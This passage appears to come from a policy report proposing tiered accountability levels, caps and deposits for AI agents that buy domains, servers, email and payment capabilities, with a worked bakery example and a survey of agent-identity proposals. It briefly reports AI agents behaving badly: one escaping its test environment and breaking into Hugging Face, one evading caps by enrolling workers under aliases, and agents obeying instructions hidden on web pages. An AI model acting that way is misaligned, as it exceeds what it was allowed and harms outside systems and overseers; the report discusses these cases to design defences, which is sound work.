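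Frequent removal doesn't end abuse where replacements are cheap. Google disabled 68% of one batch of 2,217 phone-verified accounts within a month of researchers buying them, and merchants kept selling. Lim and colleagues found that blocklists caught phishing domains imitating the US Postal Service after a median of 1.4 days, compared with 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains generally. The Postal Service was still the second most imitated brand in their data. Heavy phishing may have led to closer monitoring, so this doesn't prove that fast detection fails to deter.

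A better test than INFERMAL's would follow a registrar that had ignored most reports and then began acting on all of them within minutes.

### Selection effects and weak causal claims

Providers usually tighten their rules after abuse rises, which can make a useless check look effective. Suppose a registrar sells between 500 and 1,500 malicious domains a month, averaging 1,000, and introduces a check after a month with 1,500. Even if the check does nothing, the next month's figure will probably be closer to 1,000. If it falls to 1,000, the registrar will seem to have cut abuse by a third.

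China's rules may have benefited from similar timing. Spamhaus (2009) reported in the week the rules took effect that many networks outside China had already started blocking email with .cn links. That would have made .cn names less valuable to spammers before they became harder to buy, and it may explain part of the fall in registrations before the announcement. It explains less convincingly why registrations almost stopped within days.

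Comparisons between registrars at one point in time can have the opposite bias. If the registrars with the most phishing are the first to introduce checks, the checks will seem useless or harmful. But a careful registrar probably does several things well, and a regression that includes only its phone check will attribute the effects of its other practices to that check. These biases could partly cancel out in INFERMAL, but nobody knows which is larger, so the true effect of restrictions could be above or below 63%.

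The claims that API access increases phishing and that identity checks reduce abuse overall are important to current policy proposals, but they are among the weakest causal claims.

A provider could get much better evidence by applying a new check to a random half of its new customers, but none of the providers in the table did this. The comparison would show how many legitimate customers the check put off, provided someone followed up with those who left. Measuring the effect on criminals would be harder, because they could keep opening accounts until they landed in the half without the check. Introducing the check in randomly chosen countries instead would make it harder to avoid, though some criminals would pretend to be somewhere else.

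## Which capabilities an agent should get at each accountability level

The cases suggest that a provider serving AI agents should let customers do more as they put more at stake. Asking every customer for a passport would turn away many honest people, while asking for nothing would soon attract phishers. The scheme below combines lessons from those cases. No provider or standards body has adopted it, and each provider would need to adjust the numbers to its own customers.

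### Five levels of accountability

The level describes the agent's principal, because only a person or an organisation can pay a fine or appear in court.

| Level | What the provider has | What it can do after abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nothing, or only a wallet address | Delete what the agent made |
| Contactable | A contact who replies and a payment method that works | Ask questions, charge the customer, block the card and phone number |
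| Identified | A principal whose identity it has verified | Exclude that person and give the police a name |
| Backed | A verified identity plus a clean record or a deposit | Keep the deposit, or withdraw privileges that took months to earn |
| Contracted | A vetted organisation that has signed a contract | Enforce the contract in court |

Caps have to cover all of a principal's accounts and agents together. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to run one free worker program but enrols four under different aliases. It spends nothing, so a budget doesn't stop it. Cryptominers on GitLab similarly used one payment card for many accounts.

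A customer can qualify as Backed with either a clean record or a deposit, because an abuser would lose either one. Deposits suit newcomers, who have no record yet. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares collateral for agents with the performance bonds that building contractors post. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the company behind an agent deposits money to back a specific promise, for example that an email assistant will write only to people on a list. If a user complains and a verifier finds from the agent's records that it broke the promise, the user receives a payout. Phishing victims would need a different arrangement, because they aren't the agent's users.

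### Ranking the capabilities

How accountable an agent should be to get a capability depends on how much the capability can harm outsiders before the provider suspends it, what abuse costs the provider, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how useful the capability is in bulk. These ratings are judgements based on the cases.

| Capability | Harm before suspension | Cost to provider | Can anyone undo it? | Value in bulk |
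|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary sandbox | Low | Low | Yes | High for miners |
| Page on a shared domain | Medium | Low | The page, but not the theft of a password | High |
| Single domain | Medium | Low | The name, but not the theft of a password | Low |
| Sustained computing | Medium | High | Not the computing already used | High |
| Publishing software packages | High | Low | The package, but not copies on other computers | Medium |
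| Outbound email and calls | High | Medium | No | High |
| Bulk domains | High | Low | Partly | High |
| Receiving payments | High | High | Partly, if the provider still holds the money | Medium |

Publishing a package belongs at a high accountability level because other people's computers may install it automatically. Mining cryptocurrency on a rented server mainly hurts the provider, but an agent could use the same server to host a phishing page or attack other systems.

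### Matching capabilities to levels

The table gives the lowest level at which an agent should get each capability. The numbers in the caps are all judgements. The last column shows how well the cases support the level and the type of cap.

| Capability | Lowest level | Starting cap | Case evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary sandbox | Anonymous | 60 minutes on a shared domain, with very little computing | The average phishing attack lasts 21 hours; free computing attracted miners | Part judgement |
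| Page on a shared domain | Contactable | Five pages; no password fields or redirects for 30 days | 86% of phishing pages on free builders asked for personal details | Part judgement |
| Single domain | Contactable | Three new names a month | 88% of malicious generic names came in batches | Part judgement |
| Sustained computing | Contactable | One small server, with payment in advance | PurpleUrchin left unpaid bills | Mostly evidence |
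| Publishing software packages | Contactable | A 24-hour scan before each new package's release, at every level | 15 systems installed Mythos 5's package within about an hour | **Judgement**, from one incident |
| Outbound email and calls | Identified | 50 new recipients a day | No case measured such a cap | **Judgement** |
| Bulk domains | Backed | 25 names at a time, with a $500 deposit | Criminals buy in batches; nobody has measured the effect of a cap | Part judgement |
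| Receiving payments | Backed | The provider holds back 10% of sales for 90 days | Sellers could need weeks to replace a merchant account | Mostly evidence |

The sandbox row is based on a service that Cloudflare (2026) introduced on 19 June. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the service's temporary credentials also grant only some of a permanent account's permissions. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that agents need cheap, disposable places to publish because they test each version before writing the next. Much of that work can be done in an hour.

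Denmark asks Danish buyers to prove their identity even for a single domain. But .de and .nl have almost as little abuse with lighter checks, so the scheme requires proof of identity only for larger orders. A registry with many scam shops could reasonably follow Denmark and require the Identified level for single domains too.

A cap of three domain names a month per account won't deter a phisher by itself. Buying 200 names in a month would take 67 accounts. If a phone code and an agent's labour cost 12 cents per account, the accounts would cost about $8, or four cents a name, plus the price of any stolen cards. The registrar therefore also has to look for accounts that share a card, a device or a phone number.

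An agent could also get around the email cap by running its own mail program on a rented server. A host should block outgoing mail from the server until the customer qualifies to send it.

A merchant can reach the Backed level without savings, because the 10% the provider holds back acts as a deposit. A package repository doesn't charge for its service, so it could accept a working contact without requiring a card.

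The Contracted level has no row of its own. It suits domain resellers, platforms that vouch for their own users, and companies that buy enough computing to train a leading AI model. A contract can set individual caps and make these customers responsible for screening the people they serve.

### A worked request

Suppose an agent asks a company that sells domains, servers and email for one domain and a small server, then later asks for 200 domains and permission to email 50,000 people. The agent might be acting for a bakery owner with a working phone number and card, or for a bakery chain that has verified its identity, paid a $500 deposit and wants a separate site for each of its 200 branches.

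| Request | Bakery owner (Contactable) | Bakery chain (Backed) |
|---|---|---|
| One domain and a small server | Yes, with payment in advance | Yes, with a monthly bill |
| 200 domains | Three a month | 25 now, then 25 a week if no abuse appears |
| Email to 50,000 people | No | 1,000 a day at first, doubling each week if complaints stay low |

The chain would get its last batch of names seven weeks after the first, and its daily email limit would pass 50,000 after six weeks.

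The batch size of 25 comes from the attacker's sum. Suppose a phisher pays $30 for someone else's identity and $2 for each name, and earns $20 from each name before the company suspends the account and keeps the deposit. The phisher loses money if

names in the batch × ($20 − $2) < $500 + $30

With 25 names, the phisher makes $450 on the names but pays $530 for the identity and the deposit. With 50 names, the phisher makes a $370 profit. To release all 200 at once without making phishing profitable, the company would need a deposit of more than $3,570. An honest chain that wants every branch online on the same day could pay that and get it back later.

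These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on what each name earns. If each name earned $100, 25 names would bring in $2,450 after their purchase price, so a $500 deposit would deter only the less profitable kinds of phishing. A phisher could also leave the first names idle to keep a clean record until all 200 arrived. The company should therefore release each new batch only after the customer has used the earlier ones.

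Before filling the larger order, the company should ask those accountable for the agent to approve it through a channel the agent doesn't control, in case the agent made a mistake or was hijacked.

### Proposals for identifying agents and their principals

A provider can apply these levels only if it can tell whose agent is asking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides that problem into parts. "Identity binding" links an agent to a person or a company. "Certification" backs up a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An "agent ID" identifies each running copy of an agent and can carry its identity binding and certifications.

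*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an ID could also list past incidents and any agents that the agent has created. Listing created agents would help enforce caps. If an agent created 20 others and each ordered ten domains, the registrar could see from their IDs that all 200 names were for the same principal.

Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may not do their job. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often made no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Companies that vouch for agents' principals could fail in the same way. A provider should find out exactly what such a company has checked before treating the users it vouches for as Identified.

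*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The login service issues a token that identifies the user, and a separate token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and when its permission ends. A registrar could check all three tokens before selling the agent a domain name.

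A valid delegation doesn't by itself show that the principal is Identified, because the user's token may be tied only to an email account, and a phisher can sign a delegation too. The delegation does prove that the user authorised the agent, which would help in a dispute over an unwanted purchase.

A personhood credential would let a provider limit how many accounts each person has without learning anyone's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one. A website that accepts the credential receives a pseudonym that works only on that site, and the issuer can't see where the person uses the credential. A person could also use the credential to vouch for an agent. If the agent broke the rules, the website could suspend the pseudonym, and the person couldn't sign up again with the same credential.

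Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so each person could hold a few credentials. If everyone could get five, PurpleUrchin would have needed credentials from about 20,000 people for its 100,723 Heroku accounts. If mining on Heroku earned only the two cents per account that Sysdig estimated for GitHub, PurpleUrchin couldn't have paid people much to lend their credentials.

A personhood credential lets a provider exclude people but not bill or sue them, so it suits free services better than bulk email. It could replace the card the scheme requires for a page on a shared domain. But people might rent out their credentials, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website lets each credential verify unlimited accounts.

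World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, offers a similar proof to people who let it scan their irises. Agents can now carry this proof, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. But Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. A provider that required World's proof would probably lose most of its customers.

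China has built a national system that hides the principal's identity from businesses but not from the courts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is, while the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither alone can name an agent's principal, but a legal authority can compel both to hand over what they know. The researchers work for organisations involved in the system, including the State Information Center and CNNIC, but they acknowledge that its privacy depends on how the state behaves.

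The Chinese system verifies each person once, not once per agent. One borrowed or bought identity could therefore cover many agents, just as it can cover many .cn domains. He and colleagues recognise that the named principal may be a straw person who isn't actually responsible. They wrote before the system's launch, which the government planned for the third quarter of 2026, and give no figures on abuse.

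There is still no common standard for identifying agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often have to work across several organisations, each with its own system for vouching for users. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST, the US standards agency. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments.

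*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) notes that some agents work through a person's own browser, so a service may see only an ordinary customer. Better credentials won't help with these agents, because they don't present any. The paper recommends checking an agent's credentials when it has them, but also controlling the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo it. A person who orders 200 domains by hand would then face the same cap as an agent.

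### Honest principals and unsafe agents

The evidence behind the levels is mostly about criminals, who give up when abuse costs more than it earns. An agent can cause harm without anyone making that calculation, by making a mistake, following instructions an attacker hid on a web page, or pursuing its task in ways its principal never wanted. In the PyPI incident, the principal was Anthropic, which would qualify as Contracted almost anywhere. Knowing who owned the agent wouldn't have protected the systems that installed its package, so the scheme applies the 24-hour scan at every level.

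*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) discusses another incident that year, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

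A provider needs separate evidence of an agent's reliability and its owner's identity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes an identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from a profile of how reliably the agent works. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would base an agent's budget on tests of its robustness, and could make the agent forfeit a deposit if it dropped to a lower tier. Such tests might catch an honest owner's unreliable agent, but they wouldn't stop a phisher whose agent works well.

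Test results also go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should change when the evidence supporting it changes. Similarly, a company's five years of honest orders are good evidence about the company but little evidence about an agent it started using yesterday. A registrar could keep the company at the Backed level while giving the new agent its own low cap.

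Even an agent with a long record shouldn't approve its own riskiest actions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) bars agents from starting the approval process for high-risk operations, however well they have performed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the principal explicitly approve irreversible or high-value transactions. But South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. It therefore makes sense to require approval when an agent wants to buy 200 domains, but to rely on a spending cap when it wants only one.

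The cap should be enforced outside the agent, as Stripe's is, because plain-language instructions can be misread or manipulated. South and colleagues argue that fixed limits on resources still restrain an agent that someone has tricked. For example, an agent limited to three domains can't buy a fourth, even if text on a web page tricks it into trying.

A spending cap doesn't limit what an agent can do with its purchases. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated server that can only read data. It pays the right price, but the server comes with administrator access and the ability to affect outside systems. In another, the agent gets a refund but keeps the access that came with the purchase.

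Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource until separate software has checked what the resource can do. In their own scenarios, the software accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The method works only if every purchase passes through that software. It could protect an honest principal and outsiders from an agent's mistakes, but a criminal would have no reason to install it.

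Providers also need to be able to stop an agent quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover only specific tasks and can't be transferred by the agent. If a service checks the credential at every request, cancelling it blocks the agent's next request. Providers should monitor for changes in behaviour as well as known abuse. If an account that has run one bakery's website for years suddenly orders 200 domains, the provider should call the owner, even if the account has never broken a rule.

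Some future agents may have no owner to contact. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) discusses systems that could acquire and spend resources by themselves. Such an agent might be able to pay a deposit, but nobody would be liable for harm beyond that amount, so it should stay at the Anonymous level. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers legal entities through which agents could do business. An agent's company should count as Identified only if a provider can check the public register and contact the people in charge, as a bank does before lending to an ordinary company.

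### Privacy and people without documents

Identity checks can harm honest people. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to their users could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and that attackers could steal the information. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why services want to identify agents at all, and what that means for the people the agents act for.

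Under the scheme, services need the principal's identity only for capabilities that can harm many outsiders. An activist could use an email address and prepaid stablecoins to register a domain and rent a small server. She would still have to identify herself before sending unsolicited email to thousands of strangers, and some legitimate campaigns would suffer. A phisher who wanted only one domain would get the same privacy as the activist.

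For the higher levels, a trusted third party could hold the identity and reveal it only when the law required it. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can share customer information in response to a criminal investigation. The registrar would then hold no passport scans that could leak, but the third party would become an attractive target.

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Many could still reach the Contactable level, but some have no card or bank account either. A school or library could vouch for them, or a provider could accept a small cash deposit through a local shop. For domains, a provider could also accept a long clean record and a larger deposit instead of an identity document. It would be harder to let them receive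 payments, because payment companies often have a legal duty to identify their customers. The scheme would leave some people without that capability, as the current system does.

### Established companies and lax providers

Established companies would find the scheme easier to satisfy because they already have clean records and can afford lawyers to negotiate contracts. A refundable deposit lets a newcomer skip the wait, but $3,570 is a lot of money for a student or for a small business in a poor country. Providers could lower the deposit as a customer builds a clean record, and return it promptly.

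A record that customers could take from one registrar to another would also help newcomers grow and make switching easier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that reputation depends on a persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. Sharing records would therefore reduce privacy, and customers would need a way to correct false reports.

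The companies that vouch for customers could also gain a lot of power. If every host relied on Stripe, a small business that Stripe excluded by mistake could be shut out of all of them. Providers should accept several ways for customers to prove they meet each accountability level, and customers should be able to appeal to someone other than the company that excluded them.

Lax providers are a harder problem because abusers could move to them, as spammers moved from .cn to .ru. A binding ICANN rule could cover all registrars that sell generic domains, but not free hosts or country-code domains.

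Platforms that connect agents to many sellers could close some of the remaining gaps. Stripe, for example, could require every domain seller in its catalogue to apply the same caps. It could place test orders to check that sellers comply, much as researchers and brand owners used test purchases to trace the banks behind counterfeit sales. But sellers outside the catalogue could still serve anyone who paid them directly.
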